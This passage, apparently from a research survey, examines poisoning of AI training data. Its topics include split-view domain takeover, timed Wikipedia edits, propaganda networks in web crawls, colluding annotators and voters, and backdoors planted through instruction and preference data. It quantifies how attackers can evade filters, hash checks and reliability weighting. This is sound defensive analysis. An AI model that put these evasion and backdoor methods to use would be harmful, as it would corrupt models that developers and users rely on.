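A 90% catch rate is also generous compared with some published results. *SAGE* (2026) compares four filters on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small labelled pictures, with 250 poisoned images planted. In one attack, the paper's own filter, also called SAGE, caught 126 of them on average and removed only about 61 clean pictures. It had the advantage of a few examples already verified as poisoned. EPIC caught 87 but removed about 40,000 pictures, while Meta-Sift removed 1,000 and caught about three. At the best of these rates, roughly 50%, an attacker could offset the filter by planting twice as many images.

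### When the attacker can test the filter

A filter's detection rate is an average over the poisoned examples available for testing, and an attacker can write different ones. The rate can therefore change, although it was held fixed in the arithmetic so far.

Suppose the filter is public and passes one in ten of the attacker's drafts. The attacker can write 2,500 drafts, run them through a copy of the filter and post only the 250 that pass. The developer's filter then catches none of these, and all 250 reach the model. If the filter passed only one draft in a hundred, the attacker would need 25,000 drafts, but a language model could write them at little extra cost. The filter's false-positive rate stays the same, so the developer still loses a million clean documents.

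Keeping the filter secret prevents an attacker from testing planted pages against it directly, but the attacker can still practise on public filters and hope that the private one works similarly. If the developer publishes the cleaned dataset, the attacker can also see which planted pages survived and use this to prepare for the next dataset.

The developer has one advantage in that the attacker must choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects it. Anthropic considers this important enough to say that poisoning somewhat favours the defender. A developer can check pages that a crawler saved last year with a filter built this year, so the attacker could not have tested the pages against it. This helps most with old data, because an attacker who can still edit a page can adapt it before the next crawl.

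### Attacks that depend on the share of poison

For some aims, the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied poison meant to make a model worse in general, with no trigger. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text and found that it roughly follows a power law:

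damage ≈ K × ε^b

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and K and b are constants fitted to the results. Simple theory predicts b = 2 because the error curve is flat at the weights that minimize it, so a shift in the weights proportional to ε raises the error only in proportion to ε². The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples may be responsible.

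Under such a law, a filter with detection rate d reduces the damage to about (1 − d)^b of what it would have been. At a 90% detection rate, 1% of the damage would remain if b were 2, and 32% if b were 0.5. A fixed number of poisoned documents also does less harm as the dataset grows, which was once assumed to be true of all poisoning.

Bias towards a brand also seems to grow gradually with the amount of poison. In the smallest model that Graf and colleagues tested, planted comments that made up 0.001% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company by 3 percentage points. At 0.01% the increase was 9.5 points, and at 0.1% it was 18.6. The number of planted comments rose along with their share of the data, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. By these figures, removing nine tenths of the comments, from 0.1% down to 0.01%, would only halve the bias. The effect of false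 facts may be less gradual. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that a larger share of false statements in continued pretraining led to more false answers, but that individual answers often changed abruptly after a long period of stability.

Honest data on the same subject probably explains some of this difference. Many ordinary pages discuss Citroën and Renault and compete with the planted comments, but almost none contain a secret trigger phrase. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a backdoor with a trigger failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. The attack by Draganov and colleagues, which uses ordinary-looking answers, also depends on the percentage of data that is poisoned.

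A developer rarely knows whether an attacker wants to bias the model or plant a backdoor. Adding clean text on a disputed subject may weaken a bias, but it may do nothing against a backdoor with a rare trigger, or even make the backdoor more precise.

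## Tampering with web sources, and the integrity and timing checks against it

How many poisoned examples an attacker can plant depends partly on when somebody last checked the data, because a picture or article at a web address can change after a dataset's maker inspects it and before a model trains on it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured two such gaps, one in lists of web addresses and one in copies of Wikipedia. Most earlier research had assumed that an attacker could change the training data, but this team asked whether someone with little money and no inside help could do it.

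### Web addresses that change hands

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the pictures from the original sites. One reason is size. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, and the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. Privacy and copyright are other reasons not to distribute copies.

The dataset's list of web addresses stays fixed, but the content at those addresses can change. Website owners rent their domain names (the "example.org" part of an address), and if an owner stops paying, someone else can take over the name and decide what appears at the old addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new owner's pictures under the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and its later users see different content.

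In a 2022 check of the domains in ten such datasets, expired domains held 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images from 2021, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. Older lists had a larger share of images on expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M.

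An attacker might need far fewer pictures. In their own copy of LAION-400M, the team replaced 1,000 pictures for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions unchanged. They then trained an image-recognition model on the altered data. The model mistook the target picture for the object they had chosen in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture worked in 90% of cases.

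Split-view poisoning affects only people who download a dataset after a domain in it has a new owner, so the team checked whether people were still downloading the datasets. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. By a strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

They also looked for earlier attackers by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a list of 3.3 million images. It belonged to a speculator and returned an advertisement to every request. They found none in LAION-400M, but they searched it less thoroughly. At least one picture had changed on 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains, and the team sampled only a few thousand.

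### What a hash check saves and what it costs

The dataset's maker can close this gap by computing a cryptographic hash of each picture when first collecting it and publishing the hash next to the picture's address. The download program can then discard any picture that does not match its published hash. Nobody knows how to make a different picture with the same SHA-256 hash, so buying the domain no longer helps the attacker.

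The check also discards every picture that has changed for an innocent reason, such as when a website compresses, crops or resizes it, or replaces it with a sharper copy. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and downloaded the pictures again from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. The check would have discarded 62% of the pictures still available, although the team had found no attack in the dataset.

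A perceptual hash is designed to tolerate accidental changes to a picture. A program computes it from the picture's general look, so a resized copy gets the same value or nearly the same. COYO-700M comes with hashes of this type. Checking them would keep many of the pictures that SHA-256 rejects, but it wouldn't protect against deliberate changes, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

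By the time the final version of the paper came out in 2024, maintainers notified by the team had begun to publish SHA-256 hashes of the images in six datasets: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team had also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check is optional, and Carlini and colleagues explain that many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

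Publishing hashes achieves little if nobody checks them. PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, already included hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one used them. An early set of hashes for LAION-5B covered the text of the URL and caption but not the image, which is the part an attacker can change.

A hash can also show only that a file matches the one it was computed from. LAION-400M's creators did not save the original pictures, so its hashes must come from a later download. If someone had replaced a picture before that download, the check would accept the replacement and reject the original.

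The paper's reviewers objected that the attack exposes no new weakness, because it works only where standard integrity protection is absent. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. Both are right. The flaw is old and has a known remedy, but the CC3M figures show why people who want as much data as possible are slow to adopt it.

### Wiki snapshots and well-timed edits

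A malicious Wikipedia edit can end up in training data even though volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead offers snapshots, which are complete copies of the encyclopedia. It makes snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. A bad edit that is online when the software copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site five minutes later.

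Carlini and colleagues call the deliberate use of this gap frontrunning poisoning. An attacker needs to know roughly when the software will copy an article. In 2022 the process was regular enough that they could predict this to within about half an hour in most cases. They also examined how long bad edits lasted over 18 months of edit history, and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from these two results that well-timed edits would have reached the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles.

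The 6.5% figure is more useful as the success rate of a single attempt than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could have poisoned. The English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles at the time, so 6.5% would be over 400,000, and no attacker could have changed that many because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. To get 250 poisoned pages into one snapshot, enough for the gibberish backdoor described earlier, an attacker would have needed about 3,800 edits (250/0.065) within a day or so, and somebody would probably have noticed. Planting one false claim in a handful of quiet articles would have been much easier, particularly as an attacker can try the same article again.

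Other languages were often more exposed. Estimates for 35 other editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 exceeded the English figure. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. Developers also rely more on Wikipedia in languages where other text is scarce. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

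### Making a bad edit last longer

The attack fails if a bad edit must stay online for longer to get into the snapshot than moderators need to find and undo it. An attacker with good timing can cut the time the edit must stay online to minutes, so the defence is to make that time longer.

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, could do this by copying articles in random order. The attacker would no longer know when an article's turn would come, and would have to keep the edit online throughout. If the whole snapshot takes a time T, the share of articles protected from an edit at a random moment is

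share protected = 1 − Δ/T

Moderators took 2.5 hours on average, so if T is 24 hours, the share is 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.5%. The English snapshot already took nearly a day, so the change would mostly mean shuffling the order.

The 10.5% of articles that this leaves exposed can't be compared with the 6.5% estimated without any defence. Carlini and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure whenever the timing was in doubt, so the 6.5% is a low estimate of what an attacker could do. The 89.5% is based on an average reversal time that a few very slow reversals pull upwards, although half of all reversals took five minutes or less. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to put the edit back.

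A holding period would be more effective. Wikimedia could copy an article, wait a day, apply any corrections trusted moderators made in the meantime, and then release the snapshot. It would have to ignore everyone else's changes during the wait, or attackers could use that day to delete good text. Based on the edit history, lengthening the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch in time from 50% to 90%, cutting the amount left in the snapshot to a fifth.

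These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reversed. They leave out false sentences that no volunteer noticed, which are the kind a careful poisoner would try to write. Carlini and colleagues also point out that moderators are slower on little-read articles and in smaller languages, so an attacker can choose places where Δ is long.

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper appeared, and the team sent them both proposals. A developer could also impose a holding period without Wikimedia's help. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so someone training on a month-old snapshot can find and remove any edits that volunteers have since reversed.

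### A web crawl has no trusted original

Neither hash checks nor holding periods work well for Common Crawl. A hash check needs a trusted earlier copy of each page, but crawlers often fetch pages for the first time. Even when an earlier copy exists, a changed hash is weak evidence of tampering, because news sites and shops routinely update their pages. A holding period needs moderators to look for bad changes while the developer waits, and the web as a whole has no moderators to do this.

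Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on agreement between sites instead. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the same pairing appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many of them. This would discard anything that one site reports earlier or better than the others. It also works only if the sites are independent, since one operator can run dozens of them.

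Their other long-term proposal concerns the people who distribute datasets. Even with hashes, users have to trust the maintainer to send everyone the same list. A dishonest maintainer, or someone who had broken into the maintainer's account, could send one company a list with different addresses and hashes that match the altered content. The proposal is modeled on certificate transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can search these logs for a certificate that should not exist.

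A log for datasets would record every address, caption and hash. Users could confirm that they had received the same list as everyone else. A digital signature shows who issued a list, but not whether other people got a different one. Outsiders could also search the log for wrong captions and expired domains. The download programs could be logged in the same way, so that nobody could secretly give selected users a harmful version.

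### The Pravda network

A publisher can also put misleading content on its own site from the start. The hash will then match, and a moderator will have no earlier version to restore. The largest known example is the Pravda network, whose websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts from Telegram. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15 million articles published on 88 websites in 47 languages between June 2023 and late October 2026, with about 18,000 new articles a day. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea. The European Union imposed sanctions on the company in July 2025, but the network kept publishing.

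Few people seem to read it. The American Sunlight Project, in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, recalls finding the sites so awkward for human visitors that it believed they were mainly meant for automated collection. There is more direct evidence of such a purpose in another Russian operation. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. The plans include imitation encyclopedias and reference sites that the agency meant AI companies to scrape into their datasets, but they do not show whether this succeeded.

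An article succeeds only if it gets into a web archive, survives a developer's filters and changes what a model says. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, shows that the network's articles have passed the first step. By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 of the network's English pages, up from 37 a year earlier. The English site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes it easy to copy.

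To look for the later steps, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chat training, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. This test could not be conclusive for Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer, so they tried older propaganda instead. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT with false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a covert Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

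Near-exact recall is good evidence that a text was in the training data, but a lack of recall is weak evidence that it was not, because models learn from much text that they cannot reproduce. Meta's filters may have removed the Doppelgänger pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. RT published its article openly under its own name, so the successful test shows that state propaganda reached a model but does not show that a covert campaign did.

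Chance also affects which web content gets into training data. Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public-relations firms, uses JavaScript to load its articles. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so its archive contains empty pages instead of the articles. Press releases on the same sites use plain HTML, and the Llama model reproduced one of them almost exactly.

DFRLab cites the 250-document experiment as a reason to worry about 40,000 pages. But the backdoor in that experiment relied on a rare trigger, whereas Pravda articles mostly compete with honest reporting, so their share of the pages about a subject probably matters more than their number. The articles are likely to matter most for events that few other outlets cover and in languages with little text online.

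### When honest publishers leave the crawl

That share can grow even if a propagandist publishes nothing new. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched for state-funded and state-run media in FineWeb, a public training set filtered from Common Crawl. Outlets under government editorial control accounted for 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%.

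Multiplying these figures shows that controlled outlets rose slightly, from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all pages, while editorially independent ones such as the BBC fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the steep change after mid-2024 to publishers opting out of crawling. They used 2025 classifications of outlets for all years, and several large US broadcasters had just moved to the controlled group. With 2022 classifications, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

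Commercial news shows a similar pattern. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 58% of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 20% of left-leaning and 4% of right-leaning ones. Publishers have good reasons to refuse unpaid use of their work, but a developer who respects the refusals, as the law may require, has a smaller amount of honest text to offset the propaganda.

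The best evidence that state-directed text changes a model comes from China. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, another public training set, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%. The researchers then further pretrained Meta's open 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 6,400 state-coordinated documents. The retrained model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

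The Chinese state presumably wrote these articles for its citizens, not for AI models, so they are a bias in the data rather than poisoning in the strict sense. But the intent behind a text does not change how a model learns from it. If a campaign like Pravda got a comparable share of the text on a subject past a developer's filters, there is little reason to expect a weaker effect.

### Search results are not training data

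Many reports of "poisoned" chatbots involve chatbots that search the web while answering, which can repeat a false page that no model has ever trained on. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating contest on a personal website and saw leading chatbots repeat it in less than 24 hours. Despite the title, the chatbots must have found the page by searching, because 24 hours is far too short for training.

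The published figures on Pravda and chatbots have the same limitation. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin claims. Of 416 answers, 5% repeated the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while calling the claim unverified. An earlier report by the company NewsGuard had put the repetition rate at 33%. Nearly all the citations answered very specific questions that reputable sources had not covered, which the researchers call a data void. They conclude that missing information explains the citations better than manipulation does.

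*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, reports a much higher rate. Two newer models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. GDI deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, so the two results agree better than the percentages suggest. Neither result shows what the models learned in training. It matters to a defender whether a claim came from search or training, because a company can drop a site from its search results in minutes, but text in a finished model is very hard to remove.

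For training data, the nearest equivalent is a list of blocked domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages. Its developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions before training, and filtered Russian text on certain subjects more strictly. A block list is simple and loses almost no useful text, but someone has to identify the sites first, and an operator can register new ones. It also misses the same text on other sites, and Pravda's articles are themselves copied from elsewhere. CheckFirst reported in 2025 that 44 language editions of Wikipedia contained more than 1,900 links to the network. The TildeOpen team has not measured the effect of its filtering and warns that some propaganda may remain.

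### Sabotage as protest

Poison Fountain, a public campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of faulty code. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the organisers want to damage machine intelligence, which they regard as a threat to humanity. A source told the news site The Register that the organisers work for large US AI companies.

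Because the links are for crawlers, ordinary visitors are unlikely to see the bad code and complain about it. But the project aims to make models worse in general, which probably takes far more pages than planting a single backdoor. Landymore wrote at the launch that it was unclear how many site owners would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter the code out. Counting the participating sites would not show how easily the code can be filtered, just as finding Pravda pages in Common Crawl does not show what a model learned from them.

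AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a related group on Reddit had 46,000 followers by August 2026. Its best-known success, which again affected a live search result, was getting the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

Nightshade is a free tool for artists who do not want AI companies to train on their work. It adds barely visible noise to a picture, which should lead a model to learn the wrong thing from it, such as a different style. The altered frog pictures described earlier work on the same principle. A hash check does not help the developer, because the altered picture is the one the artist published.

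Nightshade's effect on commercial models is unknown. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, an article on a Russian news site, notes that nobody can prove that such tools work on a wide scale. AI companies seldom comment on these tools, and they clean their data before training. Artists also have to alter pictures one at a time, which limits how many they can protect. Developers can defend against Nightshade by leaving out the work of artists who object, although this would not work against a propagandist. Most people who use the tool would presumably be satisfied with having their work left out.

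## Poisoning by paid annotators, data contributors and users

Paid annotators, dataset contributors and chatbot users give their data directly to the developer, while propagandists and protesters depend on a crawler collecting their pages and no filter removing them. The developer uses the contributed data in fine-tuning, where datasets are small and each item has more influence on the model. But the developer can also use controls that aren't possible on the open web, such as asking several people the same question and tracking each person's performance.

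### How a judgment becomes a training signal

If an annotator marks a comment as toxic, training adjusts a classifier to label that comment and similar ones the same way. A model trains on written examples much as it trains on web text in pretraining, except that it learns to predict a good response to an instruction.

Preference data passes through the second model mentioned earlier, which is called a reward model. The developer trains it to give each answer a score r that agrees with the annotators' choices. For one chosen and one rejected answer, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

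loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) ]

The reward model's loss is 0.69 when it gives both answers the same score, and falls to 0.05 when it scores the annotator's chosen answer 3 points higher. The reward model then scores new answers from the language model, so the annotators' choices affect many answers they never read.

A thumbs-up can also feed into a reward signal, as it did in OpenAI's April 2025 update. Some training methods skip the reward model and instead train the model to make answers that users liked more likely and answers they disliked less likely.

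One example makes up 0.02% of a 5,000-example fine-tuning set, whereas a 1,000-token web page makes up about one nine-billionth of the Olmo 3 pool. An annotator may also control more of each example than a web author would expect to. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) note that in a public Anthropic preference dataset, the same annotator chose each prompt and ranked the two answers.

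### Known answers and majority votes

Many controls in crowd work target people who click at random to finish sooner. The usual control is a question with a known answer. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), crowd workers labelled posts about well-being in bundles of 30, and three posts in each bundle came with an instruction to choose a particular label. The researchers excluded anyone who failed at least two of these three checks. A worker choosing at random between two labels would fail that test about half the time, so few random clickers would get through several bundles.

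A saboteur can pass a check that only tests whether workers read the instructions. Hidden checks, which look like ordinary items but have answers an expert settled beforehand, are harder to pass. But if 50 of a worker's 1,000 items are hidden checks and the worker lies on 20 items at random, about one lie will land on a check, and the worker will still score 98% on the checks. If all 20 lies concern one company, the hidden checks may not include any of them.

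The developer can also give each item to several workers and keep the majority's label. If a share p of the workers collude, and the developer assigns three workers to each item at random, the colluders hold a majority on a share

3p²(1 − p) + p³

of the items. The first term is the chance that exactly two of the three are colluders, and the other is the chance that all three are. With p = 0.1, this is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%. The same calculation for five labellers adds up the chances of three, four and five colluders:

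| Workers who collude | Majority with three labellers | Majority with five labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Extra labellers help a lot against a small group of attackers but much less against a large one, and every extra label costs money. Even 2.8% may be too much, because that is 2,800 items in a set of 100,000, and some of the backdoors described earlier needed only a few hundred examples.

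The table assumes that honest workers never make mistakes. If 10% of workers collude, honest workers get one item in ten wrong, and there are only two labels, then each label on a targeted item has a 19% chance (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) of favouring the attacker. With three labellers per item, the attacker wins 9.5% of the targeted items.

The table's figures also hold only if tasks are assigned at random. On a platform where workers choose their own tasks, colluders can agree to label the same items. If they do a tenth of the labeling and put exactly two of their labels on each item they work on, they control 15% of the items instead of 2.8%.

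Finally, the calculation assumes that each account belongs to a different person. If 100 honest workers have one account each, someone with 11 equally active accounts does about a tenth of the work, and someone with 43 does about 30%. People can buy extra accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher found Facebook posts in which people traded worker IDs for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd-work platform.

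In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academics. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had an internet address that matched another participant's in the first three of its four numbers, while no participants on Prolific did. Such a match may indicate one person with many accounts or a group working together, but strangers who use the same network can match too.

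None of these controls covers a break-in at the company that supplies the workers, such as the breach at Mercor.

### Estimating how reliable each worker is

A majority vote gives a careless worker as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979) offered an alternative in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which they illustrated with doctors who disagreed about patients. For each worker w, their method estimates π_w(j, k), the probability that w gives the label k when the true label is j. If p_j is the share of items whose true label is j, then for a single item

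P(true label is j) ∝ p_j × ∏ π_w(j, k_w)

Here k_w is the label that worker w gave, and ∏ means multiplying over all the workers who labelled the item. The sign ∝ means the program still has to scale the results so that the probabilities of all possible labels add up to 1.

Nobody knows the true labels at the start, so the program begins with the majority vote. It uses that to estimate how often each worker is right, then uses those rates to recalculate the probable true labels. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

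Suppose "safe" and "harmful" answers are equally common. A worker who is right 95% of the time calls an answer safe, and two workers who are right 60% of the time call it harmful. The probability of getting these three labels is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the answer is safe and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is harmful. The probability that the answer is safe is therefore 0.152/0.170, or 89%, so the more accurate worker's label outweighs the other two.

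A patient attacker can exploit this by labelling most items honestly. The worker who lied on 20 of 1,000 items has an estimated accuracy of about 98%. Suppose this worker labels a harmful answer "safe", and two honest workers with 80% accuracy label it "harmful". The products are 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.039 for "safe" and 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.013 for "harmful", so the method gives "safe" a 75% probability. A majority vote would have correctly labelled the answer "harmful".

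The method goes wrong here because it assumes that a worker's error rate is the same for every item with the same true label. It also assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but colluders coordinate their answers. Agreement between workers is its only evidence of accuracy, so a large enough group that always agrees can look like the best workers on the project. Known-answer questions help because they provide evidence from outside the group. A developer can also limit how much weight one worker gets, or have staff review every item on which a highly rated worker overruled the rest.

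### Poisoned instruction data

Written examples are harder to check by voting, because two people rarely write the same response. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied collections of instructions and responses that anyone can contribute to. They fine-tuned models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, with 100 poisoned examples spread over five of them. The poisoned examples all mentioned James Bond and were meant to make the model judge any text containing that name as positive.

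The team tested the model on 13 tasks that it had not trained on, such as detecting insults or rating food reviews. When the poisoned examples had false labels, the model misjudged 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned Bond. When they had correct labels, it misjudged 55.6%, rising to 77.6% when the team used 400 poisoned examples. Repeated labelling would not have caught the correctly labelled examples, because every honest reviewer would have confirmed the label.

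Discarding the 6.3% of training examples that the model found hardest to learn removed half the false-label poison. After retraining, the model misjudged 35.2% of the test texts, and its ordinary accuracy was 3% lower. The filter worked far less well when the team measured difficulty after six passes through the data instead of two. By then the model had learned the poison too well, and removing half of it would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training set.

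These models are old, but developers still collect examples from outsiders. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes instruction tuning as susceptible to poisoning, especially when the data is human-annotated or open-source.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested whether an attacker could instead make the finished model reveal questions that other people contributed, which may be private or commercially valuable. They added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones, mostly mathematics problems in the main test, and fine-tuned four open models. When they queried a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly, it reproduced 2.38% of the training questions almost word for word without the poison and 8.44% with it. With only 50 poisoned examples the figure was 8.84%, so the extra 50 did not strengthen the attack in this case.

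They also tested a weaker attacker, who can only chat with a model the developer hosts and cannot write its responses. The leak rate was 3.49%, still above the rate without poison.

Furukawa and Oprea then ran four filters on the 5,140 examples and reported the results as F1 scores. F1 combines recall, which is another name for the detection rate, with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned. The formula is

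F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and low if either precision or recall is low. A filter that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% here, but a precision of about 2% and an F1 of only 0.04.

The best F1 score was 0.378, from a program that learns what normal text looks like and flags unusual responses. Its precision was 0.369 and its recall 0.388, which means it flagged about 103 examples, including 38 of the 98 poisoned ones that remained after duplicates were removed. About 60 poisoned examples would still have reached the model, more than the 50 that had already been enough for the full effect.

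The researchers set three of the filters to flag a fixed 2% of the data, a figure they chose because they knew how much of the data was poisoned. A real developer would have to guess. Even with this advantage, five of the ten combinations of filter and text caught none of the poisoned examples. A language model that judged the quality of each example caught about 4% of them. The poisoned examples are well-written mathematics questions and requests for such questions, so a filter has little to detect in any one of them.

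### Poisoned preferences

Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker who works as an annotator, writing prompts and ranking answers. On a small share of the items, the annotator puts a secret word in a harmful request and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the trained model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering part of the Anthropic dataset and training Llama 2 models on it.

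Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 examples, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the secret word was present, its accuracy at telling the safer answer from the more harmful one fell from 75% to 44%, meaning it rated the harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change.

Getting the behaviour into the language model itself was much harder, and took about 5% of the data, or over 2,000 examples, for models of both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 3% was enough if the developer went through the prompts twice in the last stage of training, or if the attacker targeted a single topic such as murder. Rando and Tramèr suggest that this type of training tolerates bad labels because it has to cope with frequent disagreement among honest annotators. The attacker also can only choose between the model's answers, not write them.

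They assumed that nobody checked the annotators' work and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages of training. A search for harmful text would not have helped much, because a dataset for teaching refusals is supposed to contain harmful requests.

One inexpensive change, which Rando and Tramèr mention in passing, would be to have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. An attacker would then need colluders in both roles on the same item. If the developer pairs people at random, colluders who make up a share p of the workforce control both roles on p² of the items. To poison 5% of the data this way, they would have to be about 22% of the workforce, since 0.22² is roughly 0.05. When a colluder wrote a prompt with the secret word but an honest annotator ranked the answers, the annotator would mark the safe answer as better, which would weaken the backdoor.

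### Votes from ordinary users

Nearly every chatbot conversation is different, so users can't all rate the same answer, and there is no majority to check a rating against. Hillel and colleagues found that attackers could use votes to plant false claims in a model even when honest ratings greatly outnumbered theirs, but how well this worked depended on the attacker's goal.

Their main test trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. Before this training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had phrased the prompts. But when asked an open question about the animal, the model still gave its original answer. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim only 16% of the time.

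When the attacker instead voted for insecure code, which skipped a standard security check on internet connections, the trained model wrote such code in 60% of its open answers. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already does occasionally than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. If so, this is a problem for developers, because models already show most bad habits occasionally.

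The result may also depend on the training method. With DPO, another common method, the rates were about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. The paper describes these results as comparable to its main ones, but they look much weaker.

Sincere ratings are not a reliable guide to good behaviour either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that, in real conversations, users tended to praise a model for answering improper requests instead of refusing them. A developer who removed every vote that rewarded bad conduct would lose many honest votes and still keep votes for code that looks fine.

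According to *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), members of the forum 4chan tried to corrupt Perspective, a Google service that detects toxic comments. In 2016, they agreed to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies. A model trained on such comments could miss the abuse or start treating company names as abusive.

### Rigged votes in public rankings

Public rankings of language models have produced the most detailed research on dishonest voting. On the site Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then gives each model a score so that

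P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the scores of models A and B. This is the formula inside the reward model's loss, with one score per model instead of one per answer.

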